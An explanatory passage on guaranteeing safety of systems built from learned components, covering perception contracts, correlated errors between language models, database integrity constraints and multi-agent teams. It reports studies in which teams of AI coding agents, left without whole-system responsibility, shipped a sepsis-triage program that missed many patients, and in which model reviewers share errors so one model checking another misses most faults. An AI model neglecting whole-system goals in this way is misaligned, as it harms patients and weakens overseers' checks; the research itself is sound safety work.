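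A simple vehicle shows how such a condition comes about. It must stay within 0.6 metres of a line. At each step the network estimates the vehicle's distance x from the line, counting right as positive, and the controller corrects half of the estimate. Bumps then add up to 0.1 metres in either direction. If the network's error is r, the next position is

x − (x + r)/2 + bump = (x − r)/2 + bump

This stays within 0.6 metres for every possible bump exactly when (x − r)/2 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so r must lie between x − 1 and x + 1.

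| True position | Furthest left the estimate may err | Furthest right the estimate may err |
|---|---|---|
| On the line | 1.0 m | 1.0 m |
| 0.3 m to the right | 0.7 m | 1.3 m |
| 0.6 m to the right | 0.4 m | 1.6 m |

The network may be very wrong in the middle. At the right edge, it may overstate the distance by up to 1.6 metres but must not understate it by more than 0.4 metres. Average accuracy is a poor measure of whether a network meets these limits. A network that is nearly always perfect but sometimes understates the distance by 0.5 metres at the right edge is unsafe, even though one that is often 0.9 metres out on the line is safe.

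Păsăreanu and colleagues propose using such assumptions as targets for training and testing, and as runtime monitors. But the condition in the table refers to the true position, so a monitor would need a second, trustworthy sensor to check it directly.

Astorga, Hsieh, Mitra and colleagues (2023) also work from the network's side. In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, a perception contract describes which errors the controller can act on without breaking an invariant, much as the table does for the vehicle. Their algorithms build the contract from a finite set of images, and they tested the method on an electric vehicle that follows a lane and a farm robot that follows rows of crops. They report that the contracts also worked well on new images.

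The method divides the safety argument into two claims. The first, which an engineer can prove, is that the vehicle stays safe if every error is within the contract. The second is that the network's errors are within the contract, and the only evidence for this is the tested images. If 1,000 randomly chosen images show no violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. At ten images a second, that rate would produce about 108 violations an hour.

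In an earlier 2023 case study of the same taxiing aircraft, *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu and colleagues accepted that errors would occur. They replaced the camera and network with a table of error probabilities, measured on a set of images, with confidence intervals. The analysis produced a probability that the aircraft would stay safe instead of a guarantee.

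### Mixing proofs with tests

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for systems in which some contracts have proofs and others have only test results. An engineer can support a contract with a proof checked in Lean, with simulations, or with a stated assumption, such as a manufacturer's specification. The tool combines these into a lower bound on how often the whole system meets its contract, and records which evidence supports which claim.

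The first case study is an automatic emergency brake, which must keep a car a certain distance from the one ahead. Three sensors measure the distance. The radar's accuracy is guaranteed if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's if there is no rain or snow. The camera, which represents a learned component, has no guarantee. The perception system uses the median of the three readings. When both conditions hold and the guarantees are, say, half a metre, the median is also within half a metre of the truth, whatever the camera reads, because the median of three numbers always lies between any two of them.

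The proof covers these good conditions, which make up 35% of the simulated cases. Vin and colleagues test the remaining 65% under a second contract and join the two contracts with an operation they introduce, called weak merge. The tool can therefore skip a simulation as soon as it detects good starting conditions. The control system also has a proof, while the brakes are assumed to perform as specified in at least 99% of cases.

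The second case study is a drone flying along a wall in wind, where assumptions and proofs cover 53% of the cases. Both comparisons allow eight hours of simulation:

| System | Lower limit with proofs and tests | Lower limit with testing alone | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency brake | 94.59% | 91.55% | 99.8% |
| Drone | 99.81% | 99.61% | 99.9% |

The drone's improvement is what one would expect from skipping about half of the simulations. The two limits correspond to roughly 3,600 and 1,800 cases without a failure.

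For the brake, fifteen minutes of simulation with the manufacturers' guarantees gave a better limit than eight hours without them, although it covered only about a twentieth as many cases. Extra cases cannot explain this result, because fewer cases should have given a worse limit if the failure rate were the same in both analyses. Perhaps the simulated radar and laser sometimes failed even in the good conditions. Plain testing would count those failures, whereas the proof assumes they do not happen. In that case, the higher figure is only as reliable as the manufacturers' specifications.

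Neither case study ran a neural network. A formula simulated the camera by adding a little random noise to the true distance, so the results show how to combine evidence but don't measure how well a real vision model would do. Vin and colleagues also note that their test results apply to the simulated system, and they leave the gap between simulation and reality to later work.

Writing the proofs may become the easy part. The brake proofs took significant time to write by hand, but Claude Code, a programming agent, wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes. Lean checks every proof against a statement generated from the contract, so nobody has to trust the agent.

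### The assumptions that researchers leave out

A chain of contracts can reach from a camera to the brakes only if someone states what the controller needs from perception. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) looked for such statements in 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on cyber-physical systems (software that controls physical equipment). They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, and gave each assumption one or more labels.

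| Kind of assumption | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| The mathematical model, including any neural network | 53.8% |
| The environment, people, faults and outside tools | 19.0% |
| Physics, actuators, starting state and timing | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

Safety was the most common guarantee, but perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the support for safety than for feasibility or performance. Assumptions specific to neural networks were rare everywhere. Those stated usually concerned training, or a limit on how fast the output can change with the input. Most papers treated a network as a smooth function or another general kind of model.

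The missing statements can be simple. One surveyed paper's safety guarantee holds if at most k measurements are missing in every window of m, a condition that is easy to state and monitor. Some of the other papers may have built similar conditions into their models without listing them, as Li and colleagues acknowledge for timing and perception. An engineer connecting a camera to somebody else's controller still has to find those conditions in the models.

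Research on contracts has rarely addressed learned components. *A Systematic Mapping Study on Contract-based Software Design for Dependable Systems* (Okumus, Ramic and Kugele, 2025) covers 288 studies found in a July 2023 search. Only 23 of them dealt with uncertain or random components, and two of those 23 dealt with learned components.

### True guarantees and estimated ones

Assume-guarantee reasoning establishes a guarantee for a whole system only if every guarantee it relies on is true, and a learned component's guarantee is usually an estimate. The refund derivation succeeded because code enforces V and B. Both are weak, however. For example, V holds even when the reading model wrongly picks the customer's toaster instead of the kettle.

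The shop could write a stronger contract, in which the reading model guarantees the order that the customer meant. The same valid steps would then lead to the conclusion that the assistant always refunds the right order. But the model found the right order in only 97 of 100 messages, so the premise is false and the argument does not establish its conclusion. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends contracts for learned components as a record of what a component should do and under what conditions, "rather than constituting formal guarantees by themselves".

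The shop also can't replace the false guarantee with "right for 97 messages in 100", because this theory defines a property as a set of single behaviours, and no single behaviour is 97% right. The theory can't express comparisons between outputs either, such as the rule that a customer's name must not change the refund, because only a pair of behaviours can show a violation.

*Hypercontracts* (Incer, Benveniste and colleagues, 2021) extends the theory to such cases. Its contracts specify which whole components are acceptable, rather than which behaviours, so they can cover average response times or require that an output not depend on a secret input. The paper also defines refinement, composition and the quotient for these contracts. The shop could then require that names make no difference to refunds, but its only evidence that its decision model complies would be the pairs of messages it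 has tried.

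## Combining guarantees that hold only with some probability

We can combine guarantees such as "right for 97 messages in 100" using probability theory, but not using assume-guarantee reasoning about single behaviours. Suppose the reading model and the decision model each succeed on 95% of messages. If their failures are independent, meaning that a failure of one doesn't change the chance that the other fails, both succeed on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of messages. Suppose the shop also adds two models to review proposed refunds, and each misses 10% of the wrong ones. If their misses are independent, 1% of wrong refunds get past both. If we don't know how the failures are related, we can give only a range for each of these results.

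| | Failures never coincide | Failures are independent | Failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages in a chain: both succeed | 90% | 90.25% | 95% |
| Two reviewers: both miss the error | 0% | 1% | 10% |

Failures that coincide help the chain, because a message that one stage has already spoiled costs nothing more when the other stage fails on it too. They hurt the reviewers, since the second reviewer is there only to catch what the first one misses. If two components fail at rates f₁ and f₂, and c is the covariance of their failures, then

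both fail: f₁f₂ + c

both succeed: (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) + c

Independent failures have a c of zero, and a positive c raises both figures by the same amount.

Dependence between failures can greatly change how often a chain succeeds. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of computer use in which a task counts only if every check passes, Claude Opus 5 passed 63.0% of the individual checks. If its failures had been independent, it would have completed 10.8% of the tasks, but it completed 25.2% because the failures clustered in the same tasks.

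### Two copies of one model

Bhardwaj's original framework requires each agent to satisfy its contract with a stated probability, and it multiplies those probabilities when agents are combined. This assumes that once the handoff between two agents is sound, the second agent's success does not depend on whether the first satisfied its contract. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested that assumption in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, registering their hypotheses, sample sizes and conditions for failure before collecting any results.

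The main experiment consisted of 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another. The missions were retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or screening transactions against a watchlist. Ordinary code scored every answer against a known correct result. A language model judge might have misjudged both agents' answers in the same way, making their failures look more closely related than they were.

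The first agent always ran Mistral Small 24B, an open model of moderate size, and failed 38% to 39% of the missions. The second agent ran each of three models for 6,000 missions. In the table, the overlap is the share of missions in which both agents failed, out of those in which at least one did. The odds ratio is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded.

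| Second agent | Second agent fails | Both fail | Both fail, if independent | Overlap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 90.0% | 784 |
| Ministral 8B, same vendor | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 73.6% | 131 |
| Gemma 3 12B, another vendor | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 79.4% | 107 |

Using a different model for the second agent significantly weakened the association, but it remained strong. The overlap can mislead here because Ministral 8B, a weaker model, often failed alone, which lowers the overlap even if its failures are as closely tied to the first agent's as before. The odds ratio is less sensitive to this, although Bhardwaj and colleagues disclose that they chose to lead with it after seeing the data.

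They had also predicted that a model from another vendor would share fewer failures than a different model from the same vendor. The main experiment did not confirm this, but a null result does not show that vendors make no difference. In two secondary experiments, the odds ratio again fell when the vendor changed, significantly in one of them. Pooling all three results suggests that changing the vendor reduced the odds ratio by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.1 to 1.8, whereas changing the model in the main experiment reduced it by a factor of 6 or 7. Since each vendor supplied only one substitute, even this small difference may come from those two models rather than their vendors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that vendors train on overlapping public text and sometimes build on the same base models, which are reasons to expect little from changing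 the vendor.

In a chain, a bad result from the first agent can also cause the second to fail. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same pattern appeared in the secondary experiments, where the agents worked separately. The overlap between one pair of Mistral Small agents stayed between 83% and 85% when the model beside them changed.

Differences between kinds of task may be a simpler explanation for much of the overlap. The missions came from six generators, each producing its own kind of task. If Mistral Small nearly always fails two kinds and rarely fails the others, then when one copy fails, another usually will too. Using a separate success rate for each kind of task would then remove much of the dependence, just as separate rates for customers with one order and with several helped the shop.

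The shared failures raised the success rate of the chain that Bhardwaj and colleagues tested. With two copies of one model, both agents succeeded in 59.7% of missions, compared with the 38.1% given by multiplying their individual success rates. The paper proves that multiplication doesn't overstate the success rate of a two-stage chain with positively related failures, yet it warns against pipelines certified this way. The warning is justified where one agent backs up another. If the shop used a second copy of a model to catch the first copy's errors, multiplying the two copies' failure rates would greatly overstate the protection.

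### Lower limits without assuming independence

A cautious engineer could assume nothing about how failures are related. If m components succeed with probabilities p₁ to pₘ, the probability that all succeed is at least

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)

or zero, if that sum is negative. The worst case is that no two components ever fail together, so that every failure spoils another case. Four components at 95% still give a floor of 80%. Four at 75% give zero, because each could fail on a different quarter of the cases. In general the floor is zero whenever the average success rate is 1 − 1/m or lower, so a chain of 20 components at 95% has no guaranteed success at all.

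Measuring how often pairs of components succeed together can raise the floor on how often all of them do. Suppose that three components each succeed in 60% of cases, and that any two of them succeed together in 46.5%. The individual rates alone give a floor of zero. But the cases where the first and second both succeed, and those where the first and third both succeed, all fall within the 60% where the first succeeds. These two sets must therefore overlap in at least 46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33% of all cases, and in those all three components succeed.

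Engineers often fit a standard model of dependence instead. The one-factor Gaussian copula, for example, assumes that each component's result depends on one hidden factor shared by all components and on independent chance. Fitted to the same figures, it gives a 39.2% probability that all three succeed. The true value could still be 33%, because both values are consistent with the same individual and pairwise rates. More data would then make the error worse, because the margin of error would shrink around 39.2% until the reported lower bound exceeded the true value.

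Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated this case. A floor that should have been valid 95% of the time was valid in 36% of runs with 250 observations and in 1% of runs with 2,000. When they generated data from the copula itself, the floor was valid in 94% to 96% of runs at every sample size.

Their own certificate extends the calculation for pairs to more components:

1. Run the components on the same missions, and count how often each component, each pair and each group of three succeeds.
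2. Put a confidence interval around each rate, wide enough for all the intervals to be right at once with 95% confidence.
3. List every possible outcome. Four components have 16, since each can succeed or fail.
4. Among all ways of assigning probabilities to these outcomes that fit the intervals, find the one in which all components succeed least often. This is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem.

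The true probabilities are among the candidates unless an interval missed, so the minimum is a valid floor with 95% confidence whatever the dependence.

For four copies of Mistral Small on 717 missions, the individual and pairwise success rates gave a lower bound of 24.55% on the probability that all four succeed. Adding the four rates for groups of three raised the bound to 41.16%. All four copies succeeded in 53.3% of the missions. Most of the remaining gap comes from the limited sample. If the measured rates had been exact, the pairs alone would have placed the probability between 50.8% and 55.7%.

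However, someone who has run all four components on the same missions can count the successes directly. A success rate of 53.3% in 717 missions has a 95% lower limit of about 0.50, well above 0.4116. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend the direct count when the whole system has run. The linear program is useful when people have tested only parts of an assembly together. It works only for small assemblies, because the number of outcomes doubles with each component.

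### Errors that different models share

Studies of other tasks also find that language models tend to fail together. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

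Part of the reason is that some inputs are hard for everyone. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) traces this explanation to a model by Eckhardt and Lee, originally about programs written by separate teams. Suppose one wrong refund in ten is hard to spot, and each of the shop's reviewers misses 82% of the hard ones and 2% of the rest. Each then misses 10% overall. Even if their misses are independent on every individual refund, they both miss about 6.8% of wrong refunds (0.1 × 0.82² + 0.9 × 0.02²), instead of 1%. The same theory allows for better results than independence if the reviewers work so differently that each finds easy what the other finds hard. The shop might get closer to this by having one reviewer read the customer's message and the other compare the amount with past refunds.

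Adding more models from the usual suppliers does less. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts k correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

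At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6 votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, but they disagreed about many items, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. Questions about law gave a similar result. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 84.3% accuracy for a vote among 15 models and 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

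Voting can still protect against an unusually bad component. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-defence program and found that the programs often failed on the same inputs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, running 48 programs on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Even so, voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

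A single program caused more than half of the individual failures, and the other two programs in its group could usually outvote it. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs. Voting cannot correct a mistake that most of a group makes, and the most common shared mistake was to use the circle through three points where the specification required the smallest circle containing them.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit of voting among programs on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30% of that gain.

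Whether the shop should look for a more different reviewer or a better one depends on how much each contributes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split shared errors into a part due to the error rates and a part due to their correlation. For two reviewers who each miss 10%, their formula gives

both miss = 1% + 9% × correlation

Choosing models from different families lowered the average correlation in one of the tests from 0.36 to 0.26. For the shop's reviewers, that drop would reduce joint misses from 4.2% to 3.3%, as would cutting each reviewer's miss rate from 10% to 8% at the original correlation. In the experiments, pairs from different families accepted the same false statement 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. Under a second method of reading the models' verdicts, same-family pairs had the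 lower rate.

A different reviewer may also help because it is better at finding errors, not because it is different. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by one model. One review by that model and one by another found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4's ability may explain the gain.

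Correlations between pairs of models are not enough to predict how often a larger group will all fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), while a Gaussian copula fitted to every pair of models predicted 2.3%. This is a real-data example of the error that Bhardwaj and colleagues warn about, though a few faulty answer keys would produce the same gap.

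Whether the questions offered answer options also mattered. At least one model answered each multiple-choice science question correctly, but when Chen removed the options, every model failed on the same 10 of 79 questions. Multiple-choice tests may therefore make a group of models look safer than it would be for the shop, because a refund decision has no list of options from which one model could guess correctly.

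### Do the results hold for stronger models?

Mistral Small failed more than a third of its missions, and Bhardwaj and colleagues make no claim about the most capable models. In one secondary test, Grok 4.5 worked first and Mistral Small second. Grok 4.5 failed only 33 of 1,901 missions, but Mistral Small also failed all 33 of those. Bad handoffs may explain this result, since the agents worked in a chain.

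*FinGREAT* (2026) provides newer evidence from a setting where neither model passed work to the other. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which come from different vendors, were equally accurate at classifying 483 financial passages. Together they made errors on 43 passages and shared 27 of those errors, so each made 35. Independent errors would have coincided on only two or three passages. Using one model to check the other would have missed 27 of 35 errors, or 77%. Some passages may be ambiguous, in which case both models may have given the same reasonable answer.

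Strong models can therefore share most of their errors, but they also make fewer. Two components cannot fail together more often than the better one fails alone, so joint failures become rarer as models improve, even if their errors overlap completely. However, multiplying the failure rates of better models can understate their joint failures by a larger factor. If both reviewers miss 10% of errors, that factor is at most 10, but it can reach 100 if both miss 1%. Joint failures were 2.5 times as common as multiplication predicts for two copies of Mistral Small, and about 11 times as common for the two models in *FinGREAT*.

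### Measuring again after every change

A certificate from Bhardwaj and colleagues applies only to the mix of missions, model versions and arrangement of components that they tested. If the shop replaces one of four components, it must measure 7 of the 14 rates again: the new component's own rate and the rates for the three pairs and three groups of three that include it. In a chain, the replacement also changes what later stages receive, so the other seven rates may no longer hold.

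Reviewers that work separately are easier to replace. The shop can keep a fixed set of refunds that staff have already judged, along with each reviewer's verdicts on them. A new reviewer only has to judge the set once, and the shop can calculate its joint misses with every earlier reviewer from the stored verdicts. The model calls are cheap, and Chen spent about $270 on the reported experiments, most of which used existing answer keys.

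Staff time would be the larger cost. To show with 95% confidence that two reviewers together miss less than 1% of wrong refunds, the shop needs at least 299 known wrong refunds, each caught by at least one reviewer. If 5% of proposals are wrong, staff must check about 6,000 proposals to find that many. Planting errors, as Song did, is faster, but planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones.

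Some checks for shared error need no judged cases. Gorbett and colleagues give a model two opposite statements separately, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models both accept both statements, they share an error, whichever statement is true. The rate of such cases is a lower limit on the rate of shared error. It can be far below the actual rate, because the check cannot distinguish two models that consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one from two models that are right.

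The similarity of models' outputs can also help the shop decide which pairs to test first. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that a measure based only on the text that 38 models produced predicted which of them would fail together on ten benchmarks.

A shop that frequently changes models will want to stop each test as soon as the evidence is good enough. Ordinary confidence intervals do not allow this, because someone who keeps checking and stops at a favourable moment will be wrong too often. Bhardwaj and colleagues use a test that allows constant checking. To show that the whole system succeeds more than 80% of the time, the shop starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.125 after each success and halves it after each failure. It issues the certificate if the score reaches 20, which takes 26 successes in a row or a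 longer run with some failures. If the true success rate never exceeds 80%, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

The certificate then stays valid whatever happens, and in one demonstration the software kept it through 340 consecutive failures. This behaviour is correct, because the test shows only that the success rate exceeded 80% at some point. The shop therefore has to reset the score to 1 whenever it changes a model, and it needs a separate alarm to detect any decline in the system.

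## Integrity constraints on the whole system

The shop may accept an assistant that picks the wrong order in 3 messages out of 100, but it will not accept one that occasionally refunds more than the customer paid. A limit on total refunds is an integrity constraint, since it applies to the whole system and not to any one component. The term comes from databases, which commonly enforce three types:

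- A key constraint gives every row of a table an identifier that no other row shares, so two orders cannot have the same number.
- A reference constraint rules out dangling references, so every refund must name an order that exists.
- A check constraint limits the values in a row, so a refund must be above zero.

*A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) treats all of a database's constraints as a single condition, C(DB), which is true when the data are consistent. Programs change the data through transactions, groups of reads and writes that take effect together or not at all. If C(DB) is true when a transaction starts, it must be true when the transaction commits (makes its changes permanent), but it may be false in between. For example, suppose two accounts hold $50 each and the constraint is that they total $100. If a program moves $40 from one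 to the other, the total falls to $60 after the withdrawal and returns to $100 with the deposit.

Integrity constraints are easy to confuse with the postconditions and invariants of single components.

| Condition | Refund example | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Postcondition | A successful call raises the order's refund total by exactly the amount | A bug in the payment service |
| Component invariant | The refunds in this payment service's records never exceed the price | A bug in the payment service |
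| Integrity constraint | All refunds on an order, through any channel, never exceed the price | Two correct payment services working side by side |

As long as the shop has only one payment service, the last two conditions are the same, and the service's invariant protects the whole shop.

### Two copies of the refund assistant

Suppose the shop keeps the assistant that answers e-mail and buys a second copy for its chat window. Each copy has its own payment service with its own records. A customer who paid €60 for a kettle asks for a full refund by e-mail and asks again in the chat a few minutes later. Each payment service finds no earlier refund in its records and pays €60. Every precondition, postcondition and invariant holds in both copies, but the customer has received €120. The shop needed this constraint:

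refunded by e-mail + refunded by chat ≤ price paid

Neither copy can check this constraint, because neither has access to the other's refunds. Shared records are necessary but not sufficient. Suppose both copies record their refunds in one table and add up the order's earlier refunds before paying. If the chat and e-mail copies both do this sum before either records its own refund, both get a total of zero and both pay.

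This can happen even if each copy puts its check and its payment record into one transaction. Many databases use snapshot isolation, in which a transaction reads the data as they stood when it started. The database aborts a transaction only if another one has changed the same item in the meantime. Berenson and colleagues give the example of a set of tasks limited to 8 hours in total. Two transactions both find 7 hours and each adds a one-hour task, bringing the total to 9. They add different rows, so the database detects no conflict. *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* (2012) has a similar example with two doctors on call, in which two transactions each check that there are at least two and then take a different one off call, leaving none. Checking again just before committing does not help, as *A Critique of Snapshot Isolation* (2024) points out, because each transaction still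 sees only its own snapshot.

The check and the write have to be atomic, so that no other refund on the order can come between them. A database with serializable isolation ensures this by making the result the same as if the transactions had run one after another. It may lock the data a transaction has read, or abort a transaction whose reads are out of date. Amazon's cloud database Aurora DSQL offers only snapshot isolation. *Aurora DSQL* (2026) describes how its developers help customers design tables so that any violation would involve two writes to the same item. The shop could do this by storing one running total per order. Both copies would have to update that total, and the database would accept only the first update.

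Language models make the problem worse because they are slow. An assistant might look up earlier refunds and then work on the case for half a minute, and locking the order for that long would be awkward. The shop can instead use the first lookup to inform the model, then repeat the check in a short transaction that records the refund just before the money moves.

Some constraints need no such coordination. In *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014) considered copies of a database that accept changes separately and merge them later. They proved that the copies can stay valid without coordinating if and only if a merge always gives a valid state when it combines two valid states reached from the same starting state through permitted transactions.

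| Constraint | Change | Safe without coordination? |
|---|---|---|
| An order's refund total is never negative | Adding refunds | Yes |
| An order's refund total never exceeds the price | Adding refunds | No, since €60 and €60 merge to €120 |
| Every refund names an existing order | Adding refunds | Yes |
| Every refund names an existing order | Deleting orders | No |
| Refund numbers are unique | Each copy takes numbers from its own range | Yes |

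The shop could also divide the €60 in advance and let each copy refund up to €30, much as Ye and Tan divide token budgets among agents. Neither copy could then grant a full refund alone. Coordination seems the better choice here because it would slow refunds very little. Bailis and colleagues estimate that servers in Virginia and Oregon that must agree on every change can make about 12 conflicting changes a second, which is more than refunds on one kettle would require.

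### Three capabilities and a forbidden result

Spera (2026) argues in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that failures of this general kind are unavoidable when people check components one at a time. Spera models a system as a set of capabilities and a list of rules by which certain capabilities together yield another. The closure of a set contains everything the set can reach by applying the rules repeatedly, and a set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. Spera's theorem is that the union of two safe sets can be unsafe.

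The smallest counterexample has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, of which f is forbidden, and one rule:

u₁ and u₂ together yield f

For example, u₁ could be reading customers' card numbers, u₂ could be sending messages outside the shop, and f could be leaking card numbers. An agent with only u₁ cannot reach f, nor can one with only u₂, but the two agents together can. The rule for reaching f has to require both capabilities. If every rule required only one, one of the agents could already reach alone anything the pair could reach.

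Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades, but makes the bolder claim that the failure "cannot be patched by better component design".

That claim is too strong, because each check in the counterexample relied on an unstated assumption. The check on the first agent covered only what it could reach with u₁ alone, which assumes that no other component supplies u₂. Written as a contract, the result is "if no other component supplies u₂, this agent cannot reach f". The second agent does supply u₂, so anyone who compares the two contracts will find the mismatch before connecting the agents. Spera distinguishes the theorem from assume-guarantee reasoning by arguing that no component in the counterexample violates its guarantee. That is true, but an assumption fails, and assume-guarantee reasoning checks assumptions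 too. The double refund happened for the same reason, since each copy's contract assumed that nothing else would refund the order.

The shop can also prevent the failure by choosing a set S of capabilities that is safe as a whole and building every component from capabilities in S. Any combination of components then has only capabilities in S, so it can reach nothing outside cl(S) and is safe. In the counterexample, S can contain u₁ or u₂ but not both, so the shop would have to give up either reading card numbers or sending messages outside. If it needs both, it can instead keep the two agents from exchanging data, because the theorem assumes that connected agents pool their capabilities.

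Spera is right that checking each agent in isolation cannot show that a combination is safe. Given the list of rules, a program can easily check the combination by computing everything the pooled capabilities can reach and looking for forbidden results. But somebody has to know the rules. If nobody has noticed that u₁ and u₂ together yield f, neither a contract nor Spera's method will reveal it. Spera examined 900 recorded tasks in which language models used several tools and found that 42.6% included a step that needed two or more capabilities at once. Such rules are therefore common in ordinary work, but the figure does not measure how often they lead to something forbidden.

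### When nobody is responsible for the whole

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied how teams of agents handle a condition that applies only to the finished product. They asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because reaching 95% meant catching 27 of the 28 cases in the test set, which costs at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide which goal to sacrifice. In some runs a single agent built the whole program, and in others a manager agent divided the work among eight coders running the same model.

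The teams' programs caught fewer cases. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, about 35 for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The second task was to recommend news articles that attract many readers without spreading misinformation. On this task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A good result for a single agent, or for a team on one task, is therefore a poor predictor of how a team will do on another task.

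Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They used another model to check the transcripts for whether any agent had tested the assembled program, found that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. The researchers compared the arrangements before and after adjusting for these three behaviours. The figures below are percentage points of sepsis cases caught, averaged over the five models.

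| Arrangement | Gain over the plain team | Gain after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with a safety lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The three behaviours account for 84% of the difference between single agents and teams. This does not prove that they caused it, because the researchers observed the behaviours and did not assign them. The model that read the transcripts was also given each program's final score, which may have influenced its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation. On the news task, the same behaviours account for only 16% of the difference, and that share is not statistically significant. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a plausible explanation for the sepsis results but a weak one for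 the news results.

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole program and allowed to change anyone's code. The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing the work, set out what the whole system had to achieve. The document hardly changed how often agents tested the program, so it probably worked by making each coder more cautious. Using the lead and the document together was the most reliable remedy. On the news task, the lead alone gained 1.5 points, while the combination closed 8.5 points of the 12.4-point gap between teams and single agents.

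Reviews by separate agents, fellow coders or the manager did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers' instructions emphasised safety. Making every coder responsible for safety did not work either. A contract for each module would probably have had the same weakness as a review of each module, because a coder can deliver exactly what the manager asked for while the assembled program misses patients. Srinivasan and colleagues did not try the obvious remedy for a measurable condition such as this one, which is an automatic test that rejects any finished program catching fewer than 95% of cases in a set of labelled patients.

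The agents in those teams all worked for the same client. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied teams in which each user had a separate agent and the agents shared a resource, and compared them with a coordinator, a single agent that served all the users. When researchers' agents shared a token budget, teams running Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, against 64% for the coordinator. When agents booked urgent patients into a full clinic calendar, the success rates were 70.5% for the teams and 84.3% for the coordinator.

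A third setting closely resembles the double refund, because an agent again acts on outdated information. Several people's agents fill a shared food order, and one person makes a special request, such as having only a side dish. In 94% to 99% of the completed orders, somebody had sent the request to the agent that placed the order. But that agent had the request in its context when ordering in only 47% to 67% of cases, because it had not yet received its latest messages.

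Paliskara and colleagues reran the orders in which Claude teams had ignored the request. They tried letting only a lead agent place the order, and they tried having the ordering software block checkout until the agent had read its messages.

| Model | Honoured after a plain rerun | With a lead | With the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 45.5% | 47.4% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.3% | 29.4% | 62.3% |

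A lead does not help when the problem is unread messages, but it did help the teams that shared a token budget, where nobody had been setting priorities. In the clinic, better instructions alone raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's. The guard may help only in this software, which delivered messages in a way that let an agent check out before seeing them.

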